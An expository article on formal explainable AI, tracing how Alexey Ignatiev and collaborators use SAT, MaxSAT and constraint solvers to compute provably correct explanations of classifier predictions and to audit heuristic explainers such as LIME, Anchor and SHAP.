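# Alexey Ignatiev and his collaborators in formal explainable AI

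## How Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and Narodytska turned explanation into a solver problem

Formal explainable AI, or formal XAI, uses logical reasoning to explain the predictions of machine learning models. Researchers translate a trained model into exact constraints. They then use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, to find which parts of an input were enough to produce the prediction. The resulting explanation is provably correct for the model.

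Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant wants to know why. Many widely used models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, produce no explanation that a person can follow. The best-known tools for explaining their decisions are LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which treat the model as a black box. They run it on altered copies of the input and estimate which features (items of information such as age or income) mattered. These heuristic explainers work with almost any model but don't prove anything about it.

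Alexey Ignatiev, a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, has worked on formal explainable AI since 2018. His first collaborators in the field were Joao Marques-Silva and Nina Narodytska.

### The people

Ignatiev worked on solvers before he turned to explanation. He received his doctorate in 2010 in Irkutsk, at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. By his own description, his thesis combined binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent Boolean functions, with the clause learning used in modern SAT solvers. SAT, or satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a Boolean formula true. In 2012 he moved to Lisbon as a postdoctoral researcher under Marques-Silva, and in 2019 to Monash, where he has been an associate professor since 2025. While in Lisbon he also built RC2, a solver for MaxSAT, a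 variant of SAT where the goal is to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints. RC2 won both complete categories of the annual MaxSAT evaluation in 2018 and 2019, and later did some of the solving in the explanation papers.

The table, based on Ignatiev's publication list, gives his seven main collaborators in order of their first joint paper with him on interpretable or explained models.

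| Collaborator | Institution at the time | Contribution | First joint paper on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joao Marques-Silva | University of Lisbon | SAT solving, diagnosis, reasoning about inconsistent formulas | 2018, learning decision sets and trees with SAT |
| Nina Narodytska | VMware Research | Logical encodings of neural networks, verification | 2018, the same work |
| Martin Cooper | University of Toulouse | Classes of model with fast exact explanations | 2020, naive Bayes and other linear classifiers |
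| Peter Stuckey | Monash University | Constraint programming and optimisation | 2020, optimal decision sets |
| Jinqiang Yu | Monash University | Learning small rule sets, later background knowledge | 2020, optimal decision sets |
| Yacine Izza | University of Toulouse | Redundancy in the explanations that decision trees give | 2020, a preprint on decision trees |
| Xuanxiang Huang | University of Toulouse | Algorithms for graph-based classifiers | 2021, graph-based classifiers |

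Marques-Silva had left Lisbon for Toulouse by the end of 2019 and now works in Spain, at ICREA and the research institute IIIA-CSIC. Stuckey is still at Monash University, which lists him and Ignatiev as the chief investigators of an Australian Research Council project on formal explainability that runs until February 2028.

### What counts as an explanation

The group works with two kinds of explanation. The input v has m features, with values v₁ to vₘ. The model assigns the class κ(x) to any input x, and c is the class it assigns to v.

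An abductive explanation, or AXp, answers the question "why this prediction?" It is a set of features whose values, once fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. In symbols, a set X has this property if

∀x. (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

Any set of features that meets the condition is a weak AXp. The set of all features always meets it, so the definition of an AXp also requires that removing any one feature breaks the guarantee.

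A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers the question "why not something else?" It is a minimal set Y of features that can alter the prediction if they are free to change while all the others stay fixed:

∃x. (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

An AXp guarantees the same prediction for every input that shares the fixed values, whereas a CXp guarantees only that at least one change to its features alters the prediction.

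A small example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates both definitions. A model has three features with values 0 or 1. It predicts class 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1, and class 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 0, 0), so the prediction is 0. Fixing x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 guarantees class 0 for either value of x₁. Fixing x₂ alone does not, because x₃ could become 1, and fixing x₃ alone does not, because x₁ and x₂ could both be 1. Also fixing x₁ = 1 doesn't help in either case, so the only AXp is {2, 3}. The two CXps are {2}, because (1, 1, 0) belongs to class 1, and {3}, because (1, 0, 1) does.

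In this example the AXp is the smallest set that shares a feature with each CXp, and each CXp is a minimal set that shares a feature with the AXp. Ignatiev and Narodytska, with Marques-Silva and Nicholas Asher of the IRIT laboratory in Toulouse, proved in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020) that the same relation holds for every model and every input. Mathematicians call a set that overlaps each member of a collection a hitting set, and the theorem is a hitting-set duality.

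Every AXp shares at least one feature with every CXp. Otherwise, changing the features in the CXp could flip the prediction while every feature in the AXp kept its value, which contradicts the AXp's guarantee. Conversely, fixing any set of features that overlaps every CXp guarantees the prediction. If it didn't, changing the features outside the set could flip the prediction, so those features would contain a CXp that shares no feature with the set.

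Ignatiev and colleagues based their proof of this duality on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis for faulty systems such as circuits. Reiter showed that the possible diagnoses (minimal sets of components whose failure would account for the fault) are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts (sets of components that cannot all be working). Ignatiev and colleagues applied this to explanations by assuming, falsely, that the model gives the input some other class, which contradicts the input's feature values. A minimal group of values that produces the contradiction is an AXp, and a minimal group whose removal resolves it is a CXp. Their proof is a single sentence that cites the two definitions, this translation and Reiter's results. The connection had considerable practical value because algorithms for listing all the causes of an inconsistency already existed and needed only minor changes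 to list all the explanations of a prediction.

### Dropping features one at a time

The algorithm came before the duality theorem. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) set it out in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, which Ignatiev presented at the AAAI conference in January 2019. The algorithm needs a constraint encoding of the model and an oracle, which is a solver that the program calls repeatedly for yes-or-no answers.

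The procedure starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input. It then releases one feature at a time, and the oracle searches for an input that agrees with the remaining fixed values but receives a different class. If no such input exists, the feature is unnecessary and stays free. If one exists, the feature is fixed again. After one pass, the features still fixed form an AXp. In the three-feature example, the oracle finds no such input when feature 1 is released, so feature 1 stays free. It finds (1, 1, 0) when feature 2 is released and (1, 0, 1) when feature 3 is released, so both are fixed again.

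One pass is enough because fixing more features never invalidates a guarantee, so a feature that proved necessary early on remains necessary when fewer others are fixed. The pass takes one oracle call per feature. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) acknowledge that the technique is old. They trace it to 1991 work on inconsistent constraints and to Leslie Valiant's 1984 learning theory, and mention authors who find it already in John Stuart Mill.

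An AXp is minimal only in the sense that removing any feature from it loses the guarantee on the prediction. A different set with fewer features may also guarantee the prediction, and the order in which the procedure releases features determines which AXp it finds. Finding the smallest AXp is much harder, because the search has to rule out every smaller set, and ruling out even one means solving a hard problem about all possible inputs. The task is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above the problems that a SAT solver handles directly. The number of oracle calls can grow exponentially with the number of features.

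For this harder task, the AAAI paper adapts a method that Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva published in 2016 in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to the hypotheses that would explain it. In the machine learning version, the observation is the prediction and the hypotheses are the feature values. The method proposes the smallest set consistent with the counterexamples found so far, and the oracle looks for a new one. Each counterexample yields a group of features, and every later proposal must fix at least one of them. On the three-feature example, the method might first propose the empty set and get the counterexample (1, 1, 0), which shows that feature 2 is needed. It would then propose {2}, get (1, 0, 1), which shows that feature 3 is needed, and finish with {2, 3}. The 2016 paper credits an early use of the idea to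 James Bailey and Peter Stuckey, and Stuckey joined the explanation work four years later.

### The first experiments

To test the approach on neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding by Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo. The networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive sum of their inputs and replace a negative one with zero. For each unit, the encoding adds a yes-or-no variable that indicates which of the two cases applies, and everything else is a linear equation or inequality. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which commercial optimisation software can solve.

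The networks were tiny even for 2019, with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained them on public tabular data sets with 9 to 32 features and explained every row, with a limit of 30 minutes per data set. A subset-minimal explanation usually took a fraction of a second to find and contained 60.5% of the features on average, from 28.5% on congressional voting records to 86.7% on a data set about glass. Smallest explanations averaged 52.6%, but that figure leaves out three of the twelve data sets, where the search ran out of time. On the other nine, the published figures give an average of about 58% for subset-minimal explanations, so the smallest ones were only modestly shorter, and finding them often took several times as long. The researchers called the advantage of smallest explanations questionable.

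They also tested networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguished between two digits from MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. An explanation took about 53 seconds on average and contained 63.92% of the pixels, or roughly 500. No search for a smallest explanation finished within an hour.

A list of 500 pixels explains little to a human reader. The program released pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, so what remained was largely the bottom part of the picture. Ignatiev and his colleagues conceded that this result was logically correct but gave no reasonable hint of why the network had recognised the digit. They proposed releasing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark ones, so that the surviving pixels lie closer to the pen stroke. This is a fair reply, because every order yields a valid AXp and the user may as well choose a helpful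 one. But the evidence for it consists of pictures of a one and a three, with no test on readers, and a better order does not guarantee a shorter explanation.

Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche had proposed provably correct explanations for Bayesian network classifiers in 2018, independently of Ignatiev's group. Their method compiles the whole classifier into a decision diagram, which then gives quick explanations for any input. But the diagram can grow exponentially. The oracle method needs no diagram, though it requires separate computation for each prediction.

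The AAAI paper compares the two approaches on one member of the US Congress whose 16 recorded votes led a classifier to predict "Republican". The smallest explanations for the Bayesian classifier contained 9 votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and obtained explanations of 3 to 5 votes, which they called an impressive result. The difference does not show which method is better, because each explanation is exact for its own model, and a network that relies on fewer votes has shorter explanations no matter who computes them.

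### Auditing the heuristic explainers

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to check whether explanations from LIME and Anchor were correct. They trained boosted trees, models that add up scores from many small decision trees, on five data sets, with 50 trees per class. Each explanation took one solver call to check. The call fixed the features that the explainer had named and searched for an input with a different prediction, which would prove the explanation wrong.

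Their example is a toy model that sorts animals into classes. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. But a toad in the same data set also has none of these, and the model classified it as an amphibian.

In his 2020 overview, *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, Ignatiev repeated the results and added SHAP. The table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

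| Data set | Inputs | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev repeat the highest figure in their 2022 paper, which opens with a story about two friends, Bessie and Clive, who apply to the same bank. The bank approves one application and declines the other, but explains both decisions by the same age range and income range. They write that such situations occurred with a frequency of "up to 99.7%" for some data sets and models. That is the rate for Anchor on the German credit data, the worst of the fifteen results above. Anchor's rate on the lending data was 3.0%.

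The figure also covers more than the story suggests, because an explanation fails the audit if any possible input is a counterexample, even one with a combination of values that no real applicant has. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced Anchor in 2018, describe its rules as local conditions with high-probability guarantees, not as rules that hold for every input. The subset-minimal explanations that the solver certified were also longer, averaging 9.0 features on the German data, compared with 2.2 for Anchor's.

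A yes-or-no audit cannot distinguish a rule with one obscure exception from a rule that is wrong half the time. Narodytska led a study with Shrotri and colleagues that measured how often rules hold, *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019). They tested the precision that Anchor reports for each rule, meaning the share of inputs matching the rule that receive the same prediction. They trained binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, because Narodytska and others had already shown how to turn such networks into Boolean formulas. Model counting estimates how many assignments make a formula true. They used it to count the matching inputs that receive the same prediction, then divided by the count of all matching inputs to get the precision.

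The team drew 300 random inputs from each of three data sets. Anchor reported a precision of about 0.99 on all three. The precision calculated by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 on the income data, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.13 on lending. The team then counted only inputs close to the original, which differed from it in at most half of the features outside the rule, and the gaps narrowed to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08. This second test is stronger evidence against Anchor, because it is much closer to what the tool is meant to do and the reported precision was still too high. The counts are approximate, and the counting program guarantees only that each is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, although the team cites tests in which its typical error was nearer 4%.

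In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, presented at NeurIPS in December 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva connected counterexamples with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An explanation in this paper is a minimal set of feature values that forces a given prediction for every input that has them, not just one. A counterexample is a minimal set that forces a different prediction. They proved that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature, since an input matching both would need two predictions. A program can therefore compute all the counterexamples from all the explanations, and vice versa. To get an adversarial example for a particular input, it takes the counterexample closest to that input and copies the remaining values from the input.

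The demonstration used networks that told a handwritten 5 from a 6. To keep the search manageable, Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and Narodytska reduced the images to pure black and white and let only a small patch of pixels vary, 20 pixels for the 5 and 7 for the 6. For the 5 they found 20 explanations of one pixel each, so any single black pixel in the patch guaranteed the prediction. The only counterexample had to conflict with all 20, so it turned the whole patch white, and the network classified the result as a 6. The 6 behaved the same way with the colours reversed. They chose the patches because they expected those pixels to be decisive, and they left larger problems to future work.

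## Cooper, Izza and Huang: fast cases, shorter explanations and Shapley values

The feature-by-feature procedure needs only one oracle call per feature, but each call can be slow because the solver may have to search every input that agrees with the fixed values. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) explains that, for classifiers in general, no method can find an AXp in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P equals NP. Martin Cooper specialises in tractability, the study of which restricted forms of a hard problem have fast algorithms. From 2020, he, Marques-Silva, Ignatiev and others studied which models have polynomial-time algorithms for finding an AXp.

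### Models that need no solver

Their first answer was the naive Bayes classifier. It multiplies the probability of each class by the probability of each feature value given that class, and picks the class with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each feature value adds a fixed amount for or against a class, as in any linear classifier.

In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from the stations the listener likes. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, "young" leads by 2.56. The method calculates how far the lead would fall if each feature took its least favourable value. The four drops are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, a total of 14.82, so the lead could fall to −12.26.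 Fixing a feature prevents its drop, and the prediction cannot change once the prevented drops exceed 12.26. Fixing features 1 and 2 prevents drops totalling 12.33, so {1, 2} is an AXp.

Taking the largest drops first always gives the smallest AXp, because no other set of the same size prevents a larger total drop. The computation takes little longer than sorting the features.

In tests on 37 data sets, the program took a few tens of microseconds to find one explanation, compared with 1.55 seconds for Anchor and 99.58 seconds for SHAP. It could also list up to a million explanations of an input in at most 12 seconds. The compiler of Shih, Choi and Darwiche could process only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, after Marques-Silva and colleagues had retrained them on yes-or-no features to suit it. Inputs had an average of 29,207 explanations each, even with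 the count capped at a million, so a user who receives a single AXp sees a tiny fraction of the equally correct explanations.

In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value while the others stay the same never lowers the predicted class. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to replace the solver with a check on two points, which both start at the input. To free a feature, the algorithm sets it to its lowest possible value in one point and its highest in the other. If the model gives both points the same class, every input between them has that class too, and the feature can stay free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again at its original value.

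Their example is a model that grades students. The final score is either the optional project mark or a weighted sum of the quiz (0.3), exam (0.6) and homework (0.1) marks, whichever is larger. A score of 9 or more earns an A, so a student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project gets an A.

| Feature released | Grade at the low point | Grade at the high point | Decision |
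|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | Fix again |
| Exam | E | A | Fix again |
| Homework | A | A | Leave free |
| Project | A | A | Leave free |

The AXp is therefore {quiz, exam}. The method runs the classifier twice per feature and needs no access to its internals, so it works on a black box, as LIME and SHAP do, provided the model is monotonic.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the method with Anchor on two small data sets. On bankruptcy risk, it called the classifier an average of 24 times per input, against 1,217 for Anchor, and its explanations averaged 2.0 features, against 2.18. On diabetes data, the explanations were almost the same size (1.27 features against 1.26), but the method took 1.8 seconds and Anchor took 11.2. Anchor's explanations had counterexamples for 64.1% of the bankruptcy inputs and 18.8% of the diabetes inputs. Exact explanations were much longer than Anchor's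 on the German credit data, so the difference in length depends on the model. But the evidence is limited, with 39 inputs in one test and 69 in the other, partly because few monotonic classifiers are publicly available.

Xuanxiang Huang and Yacine Izza extended the list of fast cases with Ignatiev and Marques-Silva. They covered decision graphs, which include decision trees and binary decision diagrams, at the knowledge representation conference KR in 2021. They added d-DNNF circuits, a restricted form of logical formula, at AAAI 2022 with Cooper and Asher. Once some features are fixed, a program can quickly check whether such a circuit can still output another class, so every step of the usual procedure is fast. But translating an arbitrary model into one of these forms can make it exponentially larger.

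| Model | How to find one AXp quickly | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, linear | Sort the features by their possible drop | Listing all AXps, when there are very many |
| Monotonic | Run the model on two extreme points per feature | Deciding whether the number of AXps exceeds half the number of features |
| Decision tree | Check the paths that lead to other classes | Finding a smallest AXp |
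| Decision graph, d-DNNF circuit | Check the graph or circuit after each release | Translating other models into this form |
| Neural network, random forest | No polynomial-time method is known | Finding even one AXp |

### Decision trees need explaining too

A decision tree tests one feature of an input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a class. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva disputed the common view among researchers that the path an input takes is a ready-made explanation, first in a 2020 preprint and then at length in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

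The three-feature example shows the problem. Suppose a tree for this model tests x₁ first. If x₁ is 0, it tests x₃. If x₁ is 1, it tests x₂, and tests x₃ only if x₂ is 0. The path for the input (1, 0, 0) tests all three features, but {2, 3} is enough for the prediction, because when x₂ and x₃ are both 0, the tree gives the same prediction for either value of x₁.

To remove the redundancy, a program finds the features on which the input disagrees with each path that leads to a different class. Here the path with x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1 disagrees with the input on features 1 and 3. The path with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 disagrees on feature 2, and the path with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 disagrees on feature 3. An AXp is a minimal set of features that includes at least one disagreeing feature from each of these paths, in this case {2, 3}. A tree has no more paths than nodes, so the computation is fast.

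Choosing a better decision tree does not always remove redundant tests from its paths. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, using a model that predicts 1 if at least one of m features is 1. Any exact tree for this model has a path that finds a 0 in every feature except the last one it tests, where it finds a 1. That path tests all m features, although the final 1 alone guarantees the prediction.

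They then measured how common redundancy is. All 24 trees they list from textbooks, surveys and papers had redundant paths, which made up between 11% and 80% of each tree's paths. They chose these examples themselves, so trees learned from public data sets give better evidence of its frequency. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, and 46.9% in trees from ITI, an older program. In published trees from two tools that search for optimal sparse trees, the figure was 55% to 75%. Removing the redundancy from the Interpretable AI trees took 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with an average of 70 seconds to learn each one.

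This matters more to a reader when the tree is large. The Interpretable AI trees had at most six levels. In the results that Izza and colleagues print, the average share of unnecessary features on a redundant path ranged from 17% to 45% across data sets, or one to three features on a path of six. In a 48-level tree for thyroid data, one path contained 40 tests, some of which repeated a feature, while its AXps had five or six features.

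Cynthia Rudin of Duke University is the best-known advocate of interpretable models. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that always agreed with a black box would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. Rudin added that on structured data with meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

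The argument about unfaithful explanations does not apply to an AXp, which is exact for the prediction it explains. But redundancy is a weak reason to reject Rudin's policy. A redundant path is still a weak AXp, so it is a correct explanation, and the reader of a small tree can inspect the whole model. The conclusion that trees are not interpretable holds only if interpretability means short explanations, a condition Izza and colleagues state.

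The two sides have since moved closer. Hayden McTavish and colleagues, including Rudin, studied pairs of trees that look different but give the same prediction for every input. For example, in the three-feature model, the tree that starts with x₁ tests three features to classify (1, 0, 0), while an equivalent tree tests only x₃ and then x₂. The AXp is the same for both trees because it depends only on the predictions. McTavish and colleagues reduce each tree to a shortest logical formula, which they use to detect such pairs, explain predictions and handle missing data.

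Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, accept the aim of McTavish and colleagues but reject their formula method. They construct trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes in which one prediction has at least 2ʳ AXps. The formula method lists every AXp before it simplifies, so its time and memory can grow exponentially. A function may also have several shortest formulas, and unless the program always picks the same one, the method can report that two equivalent trees differ. McTavish and colleagues require this consistency, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that ordinary programming languages guarantee it.

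They prove that polynomial-time algorithms can do all three tasks. To check whether two trees are equivalent, it is enough to compare their paths in pairs, because the trees differ exactly when some input can follow a path to one class in the first tree and a path to another class in the second. Their algorithms were orders of magnitude faster on trees that trigger the worst case, but this does not show how often ordinary trees trigger it.

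### Shorter explanations with weaker guarantees

An AXp can still be too long to read, like the 500-pixel explanations of handwritten digits. Dropping any feature from it means promising less.

One option is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) takes up this approach, on which Izza, Ignatiev, Narodytska, Cooper and Marques-Silva had reported first results in 2021. A weak probabilistic AXp is a set X of features for which

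Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) ≥ δ

where δ is a threshold that the user chooses, such as 0.95. With δ = 1 and every input possible, this is an ordinary weak AXp. In the three-feature example, suppose that all eight inputs are equally likely. Fixing x₃ = 0 alone gives class 0 with probability 0.75, so for δ = 0.75 the explanation of (1, 0, 0) shrinks from {2, 3} to {3}.

Minimality becomes harder to guarantee because fixing more features can now lower the probability. Fixing x₁ = 1 as well, for example, reduces it from 0.75 to 0.5. The usual procedure assumes this never happens. If it frees feature 2 first, the probability for the remaining set {1, 3} is below the threshold, so it fixes feature 2 again. It then frees feature 1 and finds that it must keep feature 3. The result is {2, 3}, although {3} alone would be enough. To be sure that a set is minimal, a program may have to check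 all of its subsets, not only those with one feature fewer.

Each check is also harder because it requires counting inputs instead of finding a single counterexample. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that for Boolean circuits, deciding whether any set of a given size reaches the threshold is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems well beyond what a single SAT call can solve. The probability also depends on an assumed distribution of inputs. If real applicants do not follow that distribution, the stated 95% may be wrong for them.

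Distance-restricted explanations keep certainty but limit where it applies. Izza, Huang, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, with Antonio Morgado and Jordi Planes, presented algorithms for them at KR 2024. The definition adds one condition to that of an AXp:

∀x. (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X and the distance from x to v is at most ε) → κ(x) = c

For the input (0, 0, 0), the three-feature model predicts 0, and the ordinary AXps for this prediction are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. If distance is the number of changed features and ε is 1, then fixing {3} is enough to guarantee the prediction, because changing only x₁ or only x₂ leaves it at 0. Fixing more features never breaks this guarantee, so one pass over the features still gives a minimal set.

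Each check now determines whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε. Tools that verify the robustness of neural networks already do this, so they can act as the oracle and handle larger networks than the first MILP encoding could. The number of inputs is still the main limitation, and the KR paper focuses on reducing that limitation.

The drawback is that an explanation means little without its ε. If no adversarial example lies within distance ε, the empty set satisfies the definition, so the explanation contains no features. A very short explanation may therefore be due more to a small ε than to a simple decision.

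### The dispute over Shapley values

An AXp lists features without ranking them, whereas SHAP gives each feature a score. Since 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva have argued that the definition of these scores is faulty, regardless of any error in estimating them. They and Olivier Létoffé set out this argument in an April 2026 survey, which Ignatiev did not co-write.

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the players are features. The worth of a set S is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary:

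v(S) = E[π(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S]

In this formula, π(x) is the model's output. A feature's score is the change in a set's worth when the feature joins it, averaged over all the orders in which features could join.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 4 for one combination of features 2 and 3, 7 for another and 0 for the remaining four. The input is (1, 1, 2), so the output is 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees this output, and {1} is the only AXp. The table shows how feature 1 gets its SHAP score.

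| Features already fixed | Average output | After fixing feature 1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.417 | 1 | −0.417 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 1 | −0.667 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel, so feature 1 scores 0. Feature 2 scores about 0.083 and feature 3 scores −0.5, although neither can affect the output while feature 1 stays at 1. Someone who used the scores to judge importance would look at the wrong features.

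The model is artificial, and its outputs are class labels that SHAP treats as numbers. Létoffé and colleagues respond with further examples in which the output is a real quantity, including a continuous function. A slightly different output would make feature 1's score nonzero, but it would still be much smaller in size than feature 3's.

Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who use SHAP and who acknowledge the criticism but point to the tool's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, which is fair but does not explain why the tool has been useful.

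SHAP's defenders have a better reply, based on what the scores measure. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, here 1 − 1.417 = −0.417, and describe how that difference arises as the features become known. Learning that feature 3 is 2 rules out the outputs 4 and 7, which lowers the expected output, so a negative score is correct. On this reading, the example shows that SHAP does not identify which features guarantee a prediction, which it was never defined to do. The criticism still applies to the many users who treat a score of zero as proof that a feature played no part.

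In their corrected score, Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but set the value v(S) of a feature set S to 1 if S is a weak AXp and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature therefore raises the value only when it turns the set into a weak AXp. In the example, adding feature 1 always does this and adding any other feature never does, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0. For the input (1, 0, 0) in the earlier three-feature model, features 2 and 3 would each score one half. A feature scores zero exactly when it appears in no AXp.

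No polynomial-time algorithm is known for computing the corrected scores exactly, so their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling. For complex models, it also checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs. The scores are then rigorous for that sample but not for the whole model, so they lack part of what distinguishes formal XAI from heuristic explainers.

The survey compares the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular data sets and on MNIST, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Létoffé and colleagues report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap ranges from 0.0 on MNIST to 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data. Agreement was fairly high for the two decision trees and low for most of the larger models. On MNIST, nuSHAP took 48.9 seconds on average and SHAP took 281.3, but SHAP was faster on several of the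 small data sets. The results show that the two methods often disagree in practice, but the researchers did not test which ranking helps people more.

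## Stuckey and Yu at Monash: tree ensembles, background knowledge and counterfactuals

Peter Stuckey works on constraint programming, in which the user states a problem as variables and constraints and a solver searches for a solution, often the best one. His 2005 work with James Bailey on finding minimal causes of inconsistency contributed to the algorithms that list explanations. The Monash group began in 2020 with models that people can read directly. Jinqiang Yu was lead author of papers that used SAT solvers to learn small decision sets (unordered if-then rules) and decision lists (rules that apply in order). The first paper won the best paper award in the machine learning track of CP, the constraint programming conference, according to Ignatiev's publication list. Stuckey and Ignatiev supervised Yu's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Explainable AI with the Use of Formal Reasoning*.

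### Boosted trees as weighted constraints

In a boosted tree model, each tree adds a score to one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. For their 2019 audit of heuristic explainers, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva passed these totals to an SMT solver, which combines SAT with arithmetic. Long sums of real numbers slow such solvers down. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2022), Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues avoided the arithmetic by turning the comparison of totals into an optimisation problem.

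A MaxSAT problem can have hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, as well as weighted ones. The thresholds in the trees divide each feature's range into intervals, and each interval gets a Boolean variable. Hard constraints link the intervals to the paths through the trees and allow exactly one path per tree. The scores at the ends of the paths become weights, which the solver uses to maximise a rival class's total minus the predicted class's total. If the maximum is zero or more, some input that agrees with the fixed features can receive the rival class. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the fixed features guarantee the prediction. Features are then released one at a time, as in the usual procedure.

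Their example is a small model that classifies iris flowers, with two trees for each of three species. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, setosa scores 0.723, versicolor −0.404 and virginica −0.416. If petal length is fixed and the other features vary, setosa's score stays at 0.723 because its trees test only petal length. Versicolor's score can rise to at most 0.641, and virginica's stays at −0.416. Setosa therefore always scores at least 0.082 higher than the other two species, so {petal length} is an AXp.

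The solver can stop before it finds the exact value, because only the maximum's sign matters. It also reuses conflicts it found in earlier calls.

On 21 public data sets, with 50 trees per class and three or four levels per tree, the MaxSAT method took an average of 3.183 seconds per explanation, compared with 16.672 for the SMT method. The slowest explanation took 42 seconds with MaxSAT and almost 25 minutes with SMT. Anchor, which gives no guarantee, averaged 10.225 seconds, although it was the fastest of the three on about half the inputs from three of the data sets.

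These ensembles are modest in size. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva acknowledge that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous, and they turn to rule ensembles, which have a simpler structure. Outside the group, Törnblom and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, report an oracle that computes minimal explanations several orders of magnitude faster than earlier alternatives.

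### Leaving out impossible inputs

An AXp's guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, such as a husband who has never married. Covering them makes explanations longer than necessary, and it made the audits of LIME, SHAP and Anchor harsher. Niku Gorji and Sasha Rubin showed in 2022 that constraints on the inputs can shorten explanations of Boolean classifiers, but it was still unclear how to obtain those constraints automatically.

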